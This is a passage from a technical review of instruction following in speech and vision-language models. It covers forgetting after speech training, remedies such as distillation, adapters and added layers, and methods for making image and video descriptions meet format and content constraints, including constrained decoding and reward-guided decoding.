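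Forgetting hurt instruction following more than the other tasks. MiniCPM and Qwen2.5-Omni, the two strongest speech models, lost about 23 and 11 points on typed instructions, compared with 8 and 4 across all tasks. When the instructions were spoken, their scores fell only a further 2 and 6 points. Most of their loss would therefore remain even with better speech recognition.

The score for spoken instructions depends on both how well a model understands speech and how well it follows instructions. A model that mishears "three paragraphs" as "free paragraphs" will fail even if it is good at following instructions. Scores for typed instructions do not have this problem.

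Wang and colleagues also tested Freeze-Omni, whose developers left the language model's weights unchanged and trained only the parts that process speech. It scored 54.7 on spoken questions, while the text model it was built on scored 79.1 on typed ones. Wang and colleagues say that Freeze-Omni avoids forgetting, which is likely given its design, but they do not report its score on typed questions.

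### What distillation recovered

To repair Qwen2.5-Omni, Wang and colleagues used distillation, training it to reproduce the answers of a teacher model, the text model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training questions were 22,456 typed ones and 44,753 in synthetic speech.

Distillation raised the student's score on spoken instructions from 53.3 to 58.4 and on typed ones from 59.7 to 61.6. The teacher scored 71.2, so distillation recovered a little over a quarter of the total loss on spoken instructions. It halved the modality gap, from 6.4 to 3.2 points, but reduced forgetting by only about 2 points. Training on the spoken questions alone lowered the score on typed instructions to 57.5.

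The student's overall score on spoken questions fell from 75.1 to 71.3 when it learned from the dataset's own answers instead of the teacher's. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the dataset's answers needs a larger and more varied dataset. The teacher's answers may also be closer to how the student already writes, so learning them changes less of its existing behavior.

### Constraints that do not depend on the audio

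*Speech-IFEval* (Lu, Kuan and Lee, 2025) took a different approach to separating instruction following from comprehension. It gave speech models a recording with a written task and added a constraint that a model can meet without understanding the recording. For example, the task might be to transcribe the speech and the constraint to answer entirely in capital letters, in which case a wrong transcription in capitals still meets the constraint.

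The constraints fall into three categories. Short-answer tasks require a format, such as valid JSON or a set opening phrase. Creative tasks require bullet points, a keyword or a minimum length. Tasks in the third category require the model to reason step by step. Software checks the first two, and GPT-4o judges the third. The instruction-following rate is the average across the three categories.

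Each speech model was compared on the same test with the text model it was built from, which received a transcript and labels for the speaker's gender and emotion instead of the recording. The forgetting rate is the relative difference between their scores, so a fall from 80 per cent for the text model to 60 per cent for the speech model is a rate of −25 per cent.

| Speech model | Text original | Original's rate | Speech model's rate | Forgetting rate |
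|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTU-AS | Vicuna 7B | 64.7 | 29.2 | −54.9 |
| SALMONN | Vicuna 13B | 74.1 | 36.9 | −50.2 |
| BLSP-emo | Qwen-7B-Chat | 73.3 | 60.2 | −17.9 |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 76.1 | −17.7 |
| DeSTA2 | Llama 3 8B | 92.5 | 89.2 | −3.6 |

Lu and colleagues also tested Qwen-Audio-Chat (33.0 per cent) and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct (47.1 per cent), but gave no forgetting rate for either. Both were built from a version of Qwen-7B without instruction tuning, so they had no instruction-following ability from it to forget. Wang and colleagues do report forgetting for Qwen2-Audio, but they measure it against Qwen-7B-Chat, another model built from Qwen-7B, rather than against the model Qwen2-Audio was built from.

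The name "forgetting rate" is slightly too narrow, because the rate combines damage to the weights with any disturbance that the audio itself causes. The speech model receives audio vectors, whereas the original receives text. A speech model could therefore score below zero even if its language model were unchanged.

An experiment with SALMONN shows that the LoRA matrices its developers trained to handle speech also caused much of its loss in instruction following. When Lu and colleagues reduced the strength of these matrices to an eighth of the normal setting, the instruction-following rate rose from 36.9 to 68.1 per cent, close to the original model's 74.1. But the word error rate in transcription rose from 2.6 to 11.1 per cent, and accuracy in recognising the speaker's gender fell from 72.5 to 1.5 per cent.

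Constraints also changed answers they should not have affected. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct's emotion-recognition accuracy fell from 67.5 to 39.5 per cent when a formatting constraint was added, though its score without the constraint depended partly on the exact form of the request. DeSTA2's accuracy fell less, from 64.5 to 58.5 per cent, but it has an advantage because it receives a transcript along with the audio.

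### Which weights matter for text

A separate group, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, looked for the damage inside the model. They trained models with LLaMA-Omni's design from text models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They define the importance of a weight *θ<sub>i</sub>* as the change in the model's loss *L* when that weight becomes zero. Testing billions of weights one by one would take too long, so they estimate it from the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in the weight:

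$$I_i=\big|L(\theta)-L(\theta\mid\theta_i=0)\big|\approx\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\,\theta_i\right|$$

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has an estimated importance of 0.01.

To check the estimate of each weight's importance, they set 3 per cent of the weights to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In the larger model, zeroing the least important weights raised perplexity on typed input from 3.12 to 3.19. Zeroing random weights raised it to 5.47, and zeroing the most important ones raised it to about 260,000.

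Wang and colleagues then compared how much each layer mattered for text before and after speech training. In the smaller model, the most important layers shifted from the later middle layers to much earlier ones. In the larger model, the pattern across layers stayed similar, but every layer became less important. They conclude that these changes are the main cause of the lost text ability.

One remedy they tried was to slow learning in the layers that matter most for text, down to 60 per cent of the normal rate in the most important layer. The other was LoRA. The table shows the larger model's accuracy on two sets of questions, each typed and then spoken.

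| Training | Llama Questions | Web Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (text original) | 84.7 / – | 58.7 / – |
| All weights | 80.0 / 72.0 | 55.7 / 38.7 |
| Slower learning in important layers | 81.3 / 73.3 | 57.6 / 39.6 |
| LoRA | 81.0 / 75.0 | 56.7 / 42.9 |

Slower learning preserved slightly more of the model's text ability, and LoRA gave better answers to spoken questions. Both also kept the importance pattern closer to the original model's.

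The evidence that the shift in the pattern causes the loss is weak. The pattern changed more in the smaller model, yet that model lost only 0.7 and 2.4 points on the typed questions, while the larger one lost 4.7 and 3.0. Both remedies also limit how far the weights move, which might preserve text ability regardless of what happens to the pattern. Training a model at a uniformly lower learning rate would have helped separate these explanations. Because the questions test knowledge, the study also does not show whether the remedies protect instruction following.

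### Training without instructions

The next three remedies are meant to prevent the damage rather than repair it. *AzeroS* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage to the instructions in the training data. If most examples that ask for the speaker's emotion have the answer "neutral", a model can learn to answer "neutral" from the question alone. If most examples ask for a transcription, the parts of the model that process speech can discard everything except the words.

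AzeroS therefore learns from examples without instructions. The developers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a transcript with labels, such as "What shall we do if they suddenly walk in on us (male, happy)", and saved its reply. They then fed the speech recording to the same model through an adapter and trained the adapter until the model gave a similar reply. The language model and speech encoders stayed frozen, so this training cannot change how the model responds to typed requests.

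In a test with about 3,500 hours of speech, ordinary training on transcription gave a VoiceBench score of 22.3. When the language model wrote its own transcription-style replies to an instruction for training, the score rose to 57.9. Removing the instruction raised it to 68.7, but this also changed the replies from transcriptions to open-ended responses, which may explain part of the gain. In a later stage that added emotion, age and gender, a version with the general instruction "Describe all the information you can hear" scored 72.2, and one without it scored 72.3. The clearest benefit comes from letting the model write its own training answers, as in the distillation study.

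Shao and colleagues compared the finished system with others built on the same language model. AIR-Bench includes tasks that depend on the speaker's voice.

| System | VoiceBench, all tasks | VoiceBench, instructions | AIR-Bench speech tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, typed questions | 82.7 | 70.1 | – |
| The same, without special punctuation | 77.5 | 66.1 | – |
| Cascade with Whisper | 76.1 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
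| AzeroS | 73.1 | 61.3 | 77.3 |

Removing quotation marks, colons and similar symbols from the typed questions eliminates more than half of the difference between AzeroS and the text model. Part of the apparent modality gap therefore comes from information that speech does not normally carry.

The results also suggest that an adapter can make tone of voice usable by a language model trained on text, which Billa doubts. Adding the second stage raised AzeroS's accuracy on emotion from 46.4 to 71.5 per cent with the language model still frozen. However, that stage also added a second speech encoder, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR-Bench mostly contains tasks similar to the training data.

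AzeroS gives up some control over what the adapter learns, because the method works only if the language model mentions the labelled information without being asked. When Shao and colleagues added a system prompt that asked for short, natural conversation, the replies left out details such as the speaker's age, so the adapter was not trained to preserve them. The adapter also cannot learn from these replies anything that the labels omit, such as hesitation.

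### New layers that a developer can remove

In *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026) insert new layers between the existing layers of a text model. Each new layer starts by passing its input through unaltered, so the model initially behaves as before. Training on 48,000 hours of English transcription then changes only the new layers and the vectors for speech tokens, so removing both restores the original text model exactly.

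Yano and colleagues used SmolLM2, a family of small text models. The table shows results for the version with 1.7 billion parameters, to which they added six layers. Word error rates are for clean and harder recordings. Text accuracy is an average over eight benchmarks, measured with the added layers still in place.

| Training | Word error rate | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (text original) | – | 69.0 |
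| All weights | 2.3 / 5.6 | 36.5 |
| LoRA | 3.2 / 7.1 | 33.4 |
| New layers in the upper half | 2.9 / 6.3 | 66.4 |
| New layers spread throughout | 2.4 / 5.5 | 60.8 |
| The same, with a design made for speech | 2.3 / 5.3 | 62.3 |

Guessing on these eight benchmarks would score about 34 per cent, so training all the weights or using LoRA removed almost all measurable text ability. Including text-only data might have limited the loss, but the researchers deliberately left it out.

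LoRA did much worse here than in the parameter-importance study, where it preserved most of the text ability. The added matrices were far larger (rank 356 compared with 16), and the model was trained only on transcription, not on spoken questions with answers. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, but the matrices it adds can still change a model's behaviour enough to weaken instruction following, as in LTU-AS and SALMONN, which used LoRA and lost half of theirs.

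The exact recovery applies only when the input contains no speech. Spoken requests require the new layers, which lower text accuracy by 3 to 10 points depending on where they are placed. The layers that lowered text accuracy least also gave worse transcriptions than layers spread throughout the model.

There is little evidence on instruction following. Yano and colleagues show the model translating one spoken sentence into French, simplifying it and summarising it, with a few examples in the prompt. The fully trained model only repeated the word "in". Three outputs from small models do not establish how reliably the method preserves instruction following.

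### Making speech vectors resemble text vectors

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?*, use an adapter that produces one vector for each token of the transcript. A spoken sentence would otherwise produce more vectors than its transcript has tokens, and a slow speaker would produce more than a fast one. At inference, when there is no transcript, a small network estimates the number of tokens from the sound.

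Training combines two objectives. The model learns to give the answers that its text original, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave to a written description of the recording. It also learns to bring each speech vector closer to the vector for the matching token, both at the input and in four later layers. For *n* tokens, with speech vectors *h<sub>j</sub>* and text vectors *t<sub>j</sub>*, the loss at one layer is

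$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-\cos(h_j,t_j)\big)$$

It is zero when every pair of vectors points in the same direction.

The model's speech and text vectors had a similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for four earlier speech models. Its forgetting rate on Speech-IFEval was −12.2 per cent with the matching loss and −17.7 per cent without it. DeSTA2 still did better, at −3.6 per cent.

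The loss varied by task, and a developer who tested only output formats would miss it. The model met 96.1 per cent of the format constraints, about the same as the 95.7 per cent met by the text model it was built from. But its score fell from 83.3 to 69.5 per cent in creative writing and from 86.5 to 67.5 per cent in step-by-step reasoning.

Closer matching did not always help. A stricter loss, which also pushed each speech vector away from the wrong tokens, raised similarity to 0.71 but worsened the forgetting rate to −23.3 per cent. Kim and colleagues suggest that forcing speech to resemble text removes information about the voice. This could explain why scores on tasks that depend on the voice fell from 50.6 to 47.9 per cent, but not why the forgetting rate worsened, because the constraints in Speech-IFEval require no information from the recording.

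The method also needs an accurate transcript for every training recording. It has no obvious equivalent for music or traffic noise, which do not correspond to a sequence of words.

### Spoken requests to current models

Most of the models above date from 2025 or earlier. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 configurations of omni-modal models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash and Meta's Muse-Spark-Open. Its benchmark, O-IN-Bench, contains 1,000 generated videos in which people talk in Chinese or English, sometimes to the assistant and sometimes to each other. The model must reply suitably, or output a fixed marker for silence if nobody needs a reply.

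A language model judges three things about each reply: whether it is in the user's language (*L*), whether it addresses the right request (*I*) and whether its content fits the scene and the user's constraints (*C*). Each is 0 or 1, and the score is

$$r=\frac{L\,I\,(1+C)}{2}$$

A model can therefore score 50 per cent on requests that need a reply without ever giving correct help. When the model should stay silent, only the marker earns points.

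Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall score, 59.6. It addressed the right request in 74.4 per cent of the cases judged but gave suitable content in only 42.6 per cent. In one example, a user asks what to do next with a wet painting, and a suitable answer tells them to keep the board tilted because the instructor has just said to. A model might fail by missing the instructor's words, misreading the picture or ignoring the instruction. The content score does not distinguish between these failures, so it cannot be used to measure how well a model follows instructions.

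Xin and colleagues also included pairs of videos that had the same request but differed in one condition. The five best configurations fully passed both videos in 19.5 per cent of 147 pairs. If success on one video were independent of success on the other, they would have passed both in 19.0 per cent of pairs.

In some pairs, one video calls for a reply and the other for silence. The table shows how often a model made the same decision for both and so got one wrong.

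| Model | Overall score | People talking to each other | Withdrawn request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 59.6 | 88.9 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58.2 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 57.3 | 83.3 | 15.8 |
| Muse-Spark-Open | 52.4 | 77.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27.3 | 100.0 | 94.7 |

The leading models usually fell silent when a user withdrew a request, but most kept replying to conversations that did not involve them. The contrast is large, although each percentage comes from only 18 or 19 pairs.

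To see how much the spoken form mattered, Xin and colleagues added the request as written text. This raised the scores of 27 of the 30 configurations. The weakest gained the most and the strongest changed little, so identifying the spoken request is no longer the main difficulty for the leading models. The benchmark doesn't test the text models they were built from, so it can't show whether speech training has weakened their instruction following.

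### The same question in another language

The gap between speech and text can remain large in one language after it has nearly closed in another. In *NYUAD at ImageEval Shared Tasks*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about images, with the question and its three options spoken in English or Modern Standard Arabic. Gemma-4-12B either answered directly from the recording or transcribed it first and answered from its own transcript.

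| System | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, from the recording | 82.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, from its own transcript | 85.6 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the recording | 97.4 | 78.0 |
| Chirp-3 transcript, answered by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.0 | 92.0 |

Transcribing the speech first raised Gemma's score by 3.6 points in English and 18.4 in Arabic. The two Gemini rows use different models, so that comparison is less controlled.

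AlDahoul and Zaki conclude that Gemma can recognize the spoken Arabic but cannot combine the audio with the image. The 18-point gain supports the first claim, because the transcripts came from the same model. But in their examples Gemma made more transcription errors than Whisper or Chirp-3, sometimes adding phrases that were not in the audio, so these errors probably explain some of the remaining mistakes. They did not test the model on the original written questions, which would show how many mistakes came from transcription.

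OASIS, a collection of questions about culturally specific images with speakers from 18 countries, does allow that comparison. *Multilingual and Multimodal LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes how OASIS presents questions as speech or text, each with or without the image. The paper reports failures that include misunderstood dialect words, sensitivity to transcription errors and weaker transfer from English. In the first two cases, the model may misunderstand the question and answer the wrong one while still following its instructions.

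## Making image and video descriptions meet a specification

A developer is building an app that describes street photographs. She asks the model to give three bullet points, return valid JSON, name every visible vehicle, and invent nothing. The photograph shows a bus, a taxi, a bicycle and a van. An ordinary bulleted list isn't valid JSON, so she accepts a JSON object containing an array of exactly three strings, which the app displays as bullets.

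Software can check the format from the output alone, but checking the vehicles requires comparing the output with the photograph. A model that names more objects has more chances to name one that isn't there, so completeness and accuracy conflict. The developer can train the model on similar requests, restrict the tokens it may output, or generate several descriptions and keep the best.

### Training on explicit constraints

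*MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built training data for requests with several constraints. It discarded images with low resolution or little content. GPT-4o then chose or wrote a task that suited each image, such as a caption for social media. A language model added constraints drawn from 32 types, including word limits, tone and JSON output, and a further check removed constraints that contradicted the task.

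The open model InternVL2.5-78B-MPO answered these instructions, which had between 3 and 12 constraints each. It often missed some constraints, so the researchers kept every answer that met at least 80 per cent of them. A training answer could therefore break two constraints out of ten. The final set has 23,000 examples.

Ding and colleagues used this set for two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning is ordinary instruction tuning on the target answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred (*y*<sup>+</sup>) and one rejected (*y*<sup>−</sup>). If *π* is the probability under the model in training and *π*<sub>0</sub> the probability under the original model, the loss for a request *x* is

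$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where *σ* again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how sharply the loss responds. At the start both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, a *β* of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.47.

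The preferred answers were the ones used for supervised training. The rejected ones came from a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, which was given the same request with a third, two thirds or all of the constraints removed, or with all the constraints but no image.

The MM-IFEval benchmark has 300 open-ended questions, with an average of 5.1 constraints on the output, and 100 perception questions with known answers. In one perception question, the model must identify which letters on a poster remain visible when its right half is covered. The table shows scores as percentages. IFEval is a separate, text-only test of instruction following, and the last column is the average score on eight benchmarks of questions about images.

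| Model and training | Output constraints | Perception | IFEval | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, original | 45.9 | 21.0 | 50.7 | 58.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, supervised | 59.3 | 19.0 | 56.3 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, DPO | 58.7 | 21.0 | 69.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 42.7 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, supervised | 57.0 | 38.0 | 52.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, DPO | 55.2 | 43.0 | 59.7 | 72.4 |

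Both kinds of training raised scores on output constraints by 12 to 14 points but changed perception scores by at most three questions out of 100. This is unsurprising, since the 32 types cover the form and style of an answer, and none requires a description to be true. Such training should help the developer get JSON with three entries but do little to get the model to name the van.

DPO and supervised training have overall scores within 0.1 points of each other on MM-IFEval for both models. Ding and colleagues conclude that DPO is significantly better, but its lead comes mainly from IFEval, which contains no images. DPO also did less damage to other skills. Supervised training lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, from 86.7 to 81.8, while it was 86.8 after DPO.

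The researchers attribute DPO's success to the rejected answers, which show the model examples of ignored constraints. Their own comparison suggests this is only part of the explanation. When every rejected answer came from a model that had seen all the constraints but not the image, DPO still produced more than half the full gain on MM-IFEval (6.4 of 10.2 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 5.0 of 9.6 for LLaVA-NeXT). In every pair, the preferred answer came from a model about ten times larger than the one that wrote the rejected answer, so the trained model may have learned to imitate better writing in general.

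### Which constraints code can check

The supplement to *MM-IFEngine* (2025) lists how MM-IFEval checks each type of constraint. Code checks ten of the 32 types, including word counts, fixed opening phrases and the number of decimal places, though a judge model also helps check keywords. Judge models alone check the other 22, including strict formats such as XML and numbered or bulleted lists. A language model would therefore decide whether the developer's output is valid JSON, although a standard parser could determine this with certainty.

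For constraints on tone, role and style, the model under test answers once with the constraint and once without, and the judge compares the two answers. The judge therefore does not have to rate a quality such as cheerfulness on an absolute scale. But a model that is cheerful by default may write two equally cheerful answers, and the judge could then mark the constraint as unmet.

A good score on MM-IFEval doesn't show that a model has used the image. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) gives an example of a model fully meeting a constraint without receiving the image. In one MM-IFEval item, the model must explain what might have led to a dog's behaviour in exactly three paragraphs, with a reassuring tone and the word "sorry" at least twice. It could meet all three constraints with a story about any dog. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) extends the list to 52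 subcategories and adds adversarial conflicts between instructions in different modalities. For example, a sign in the photograph could tell the model to answer in French.

### Video descriptions with constraints on content

*OmniCap-IF* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) added constraints on what a description says. Its benchmark has 1,920 instructions for 480 videos with sound, with an average of 6.9 constraints per instruction. The 50 constraint types include format constraints, such as using JSON arrays, and content constraints, such as naming an object, describing a voice or giving the time of an event. A language model drafted the instructions and checklists. Annotators then changed 53.1 per cent of the drafts and rewrote another 22.7 per cent.

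To check format, a language model first extracts the relevant structure from the answer, and code then tests it against the rule. This is more exact than a judge's verdict, but the language model could hide an error by repairing a missing bracket during extraction. For times, code measures how much two intervals overlap. If a taxi is visible from second 10 to second 18 and the description gives 12 to 20, the intervals share 6 seconds out of a combined 10, so the score is 0.6, which passes the threshold of 0.5.

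For other content, a judge model reads the description and answers preset questions about it. This method detects omissions better than invented details. A question about vans will reveal that the description left out a van, but an invented tram will go unnoticed unless one of the questions is about trams.

Wang and colleagues made the answers in the 54,000-example training set in stages. A captioning model described each video. Gemini 3 Flash then worked from that description, handling two or three content constraints at a time, merging the results, and applying the format last. In a check of 500 examples, the staged method gave a better answer than a single attempt in 96.3 per cent of cases. But because Gemini wrote from the caption, the training answer would also leave out anything the captioning model missed.

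The results are summarised by the constraint rate, which is the average share of constraints met, and the instruction rate, which is the share of instructions with every constraint met. A description that has three entries, is valid JSON and contains nothing invented but omits the van would have a constraint rate of 75 per cent and an instruction rate of zero. The fine-tuned models in the table started from Qwen2.5-Omni, which had already lost some of the instruction-following ability of the text model it was built from.

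| Model | All constraints | Format | Content | Whole instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3 | 94.8 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7 | 90.5 | 75.0 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49.2 | 63.0 | 41.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 70.7 | 90.4 | 59.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 40.1 | 52.5 | 33.0 | 0.8 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 66.7 | 87.7 | 54.6 | 7.9 |

After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on format but remained almost 16 points behind on content. Its content score still rose by 18 points, unlike perception in MM-IFEval, probably because these training answers had to meet constraints on content as well as form. Fine-tuning on WhatIfVis likewise improved how models used an image when the training examples depended on the image.

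Some of the gain may be specific to this benchmark, because the training instructions came from the same list of constraint types. On IF-VidCap, which tests instructions about silent video, the 7-billion-parameter model's constraint rate rose by only 4.7 points, from 56.5 to 61.2. IF-VidCap also leaves out sound, which was involved in the largest gains on OmniCap-IF. Scores there rose by 21 points for constraints that combine sound and picture, 17 for sound alone and 11 for picture alone. The smaller gains for picture alone are the relevant ones for a street photograph.

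Wang and colleagues found that the most common errors in model responses were missing keys or mismatched brackets in JSON, incorrectly formatted timestamps, events placed at the wrong time, and misidentified or omitted cuts between shots. Giving a model more frames per second made its formatting worse, which they attribute to the number of visual tokens.

Wang and colleagues also found that five models met fewer of the same content constraints when asked for Markdown tables or ordered lists than when asked for plain text, and fewer still when asked for JSON or forced keywords. They conclude that producing strict syntax takes capacity away from reasoning about the video, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. A model might also leave things out because it writes shorter entries in JSON.

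### Excluding tokens that break the format

Constrained decoding removes bracket errors without training. For example, a developer writes a schema that requires an object with one key, "points", whose value is an array of exactly three strings. Software turns the schema into a set of states, each with a list of tokens allowed next. At the start, it allows only an opening brace or a space, so the model cannot begin with "Here is your description". After the key, it allows only a colon, and it continues to restrict tokens in this way until the closing brace.

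If *A* is the set of allowed tokens at some step and *p*(*v*) the model's probability for token *v*, the software replaces it with

$$p'(v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{a\in A}p(a)} & \text{if } v\in A\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The next table gives invented probabilities for two points in the developer's output.

| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| After the third string | Comma 0.6, closing bracket 0.3, other 0.1 | Closing bracket 1 |
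| Inside a string, after "a bus and a" | "tram" 0.5, "taxi" 0.3, other words 0.2 | Unchanged |

In the first row, the model would probably have added a fourth point, but the schema prevents it. In the second, the model will probably invent a tram, because "tram" and "taxi" are both valid JSON and the software enforcing the schema has no access to the photograph.

A stricter schema can force the model to give false details. If it demands three vehicles and the street has only two, the model has to invent a third. If it allows only "bus", "car" and "bicycle", the model has to mislabel a van. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) says that the method guarantees complete adherence to the schema, and notes that it is difficult to write schemas that are neither too strict nor too loose. The guarantee also depends on the model finishing the JSON before it reaches a length limit, and on the software supporting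 every rule in the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) therefore compares tools by their coverage of the JSON Schema standard, their speed and their effect on accuracy.

*Lot Machine* (Zinnen, Mund and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on German auction catalogues from the early twentieth century. Each model had to extract every lot on a page into fields such as artist, title and dimensions. The score, from 0 to 1, compares these fields with a human-checked version and penalises wrong values and missing or extra fields.

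| Model | Schema in the prompt | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The effects are small and go in both directions. The constrained runs also received the schema as a setting instead of in the prompt, so two things changed at once. The compressed models that Zinnen and colleagues ran on their own hardware needed constrained decoding, because they never produced valid JSON from a prompt alone. With it, they scored 0.61 and 0.72.

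Valid JSON could still contain the wrong text. The weaker local model got about a quarter of characters wrong when it copied the printed entries. In early trials, Gemini models also kept generating dots without stopping when they copied the dotted line between a description and its price. JSON syntax does not prevent this, because a string can contain any number of dots. Zinnen and colleagues fixed the problem with an instruction in the prompt. They tested printed pages, so their results do not show whether constrained decoding makes a model better or worse at describing a street.

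Tests on text models show larger effects. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constrained decoding raised one weak model's accuracy from 0 to 75 per cent. But it cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B, a much larger model, from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent, though accuracy recovered to 100 per cent when the model could repair its answers. The paper attributes the drop to the rules pushing the model into token sequences it would rarely generate. The software checks only whether the output can still end as valid JSON, so the only token it permits may be one to which the model had given a very low probability, and the rest of the output has to follow from that token.

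### Scoring candidate sentences against the image

Whether a description meets the remaining demands, to name every vehicle and invent nothing, depends on the photograph. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) addresses these demands by having the model propose several candidates for the next sentence and keeping the one that scores best against the image, without changing the language model's weights.

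Two reward models provide the scores, one for precision and one for recall. Precision is the share of objects named in the description that are in the image, and recall is the share of objects in the image that the description names. The description "A bus" has perfect precision for the street photograph but names only one of the four vehicles.

The precision reward, *r*<sub>hal</sub>, comes from PaliGemma, a small vision-language model. Mañas and colleagues fine-tuned it on pairs of descriptions in which one contains invented details, using the loss

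$$-\log\sigma\big(r^+-r^-\big)+(r^+-1)^2+(r^-)^2$$

where *r*<sup>+</sup> is the score of the better description and *r*<sup>−</sup> that of the worse one. The first term pushes the two scores apart, and the others pull them towards 1 and 0, so that the result is easy to combine with another score.

The recall reward, *r*<sub>rec</sub>, needs no training. An object detector lists what it finds in the image, and a grammar tool extracts the nouns from the description. Each noun counts as a match if its meaning is close enough to that of a detected object. The reward is the number of matches divided by the number of detected objects. A weight *w* between 0 and 1 combines the two rewards:

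$$s=w\,r_{\text{hal}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{rec}}$$

Suppose the detector finds the bus, taxi, bicycle and van, and the model proposes three opening sentences. The values of *r*<sub>hal</sub> below are invented.

| Candidate | *r*<sub>hal</sub> | *r*<sub>rec</sub> | Score, *w* = 0.75 | Score, *w* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A bus stands at the kerb." | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| "A bus and a taxi wait beside a bicycle." | 0.80 | 0.75 | **0.79** | 0.76 |
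| "A bus, a taxi, a bicycle and a van surround a fountain." | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.48 | **0.83** |

With the higher weight, the software keeps the second sentence, which is true but leaves out the van. With the lower weight, it keeps the third, which names every vehicle but also mentions a fountain that isn't there. At *w* = 1, it would keep the cautious first sentence. The model then proposes new continuations of the chosen sentence, and the software scores the description so far with each one added. A later sentence can still add the van, but the fountain stays in the description once chosen. If none of the candidates names the van, changing the weight will not produce one that does.

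### Precision, recall and computing time

Mañas and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 30 candidates per sentence. The table gives results in per cent for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and AMBER, a benchmark that tests whether models invent objects. In the "ordinary" row, the model always chose its most probable token. Each cell lists the share of named objects that the model invented, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object, and recall.

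| Decoding | COCO | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 48.9 / 81.3 | 7.6 / 31.8 / 49.3 |
| Ordinary, prompt asks for accuracy | 13.5 / 44.0 / 80.4 | 6.7 / 29.1 / 49.4 |
| *w* = 1 | 4.5 / 18.2 / 76.0 | 3.4 / 15.9 / 52.4 |
| *w* = 0.5 | 5.3 / 22.5 / 78.6 | 4.4 / 25.4 / 60.8 |
| *w* = 0.25 | 7.7 / 32.6 / 81.6 | 6.5 / 37.7 / 63.8 |
| *w* = 0 | 24.2 / 73.4 / 85.2 | 14.8 / 65.0 / 64.3 |

Lowering the weight raises recall every time and, with one small exception, also raises the share of invented objects, so the weight works as a control. Some weights also improve on ordinary decoding without a tradeoff. On COCO, a weight of 0.25 halved the share of invented objects at the same recall. On AMBER, a weight of 0.5 improved all three figures.

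No setting meets the developer's requirement of "nothing invented". Even at *w* = 1, 18 per cent of descriptions on COCO contained an invented object. On AMBER at *w* = 0.25, a smaller share of the named objects was invented than with ordinary decoding, but more descriptions contained an invented object, presumably because the descriptions named more objects. Since a single invented tram violates her requirement, she should judge settings by the share of descriptions that contain an invented object.

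One published example uses a photograph of a hillside in autumn with a boat on a river. The description from ordinary decoding left out the boat. At *w* = 1, the description mentioned the boat and included nothing that wasn't in the photograph. At 0.5 it added more boats, and at 0 it added a train carriage and a bridge.

Newer models improved less. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B put an invented object in 20.5 per cent of its descriptions on COCO with ordinary decoding, 16.8 per cent at *w* = 0.5 with the same recall, and 15.5 per cent at *w* = 1. Its developers had already trained it to avoid such errors, and the researchers sampled its candidates at a lower temperature, which makes them more alike and leaves less to choose between. Asking this model for accuracy in the prompt lengthened its descriptions from 92 to 160 words on average and raised the share with an invented object to 25.2 per cent.

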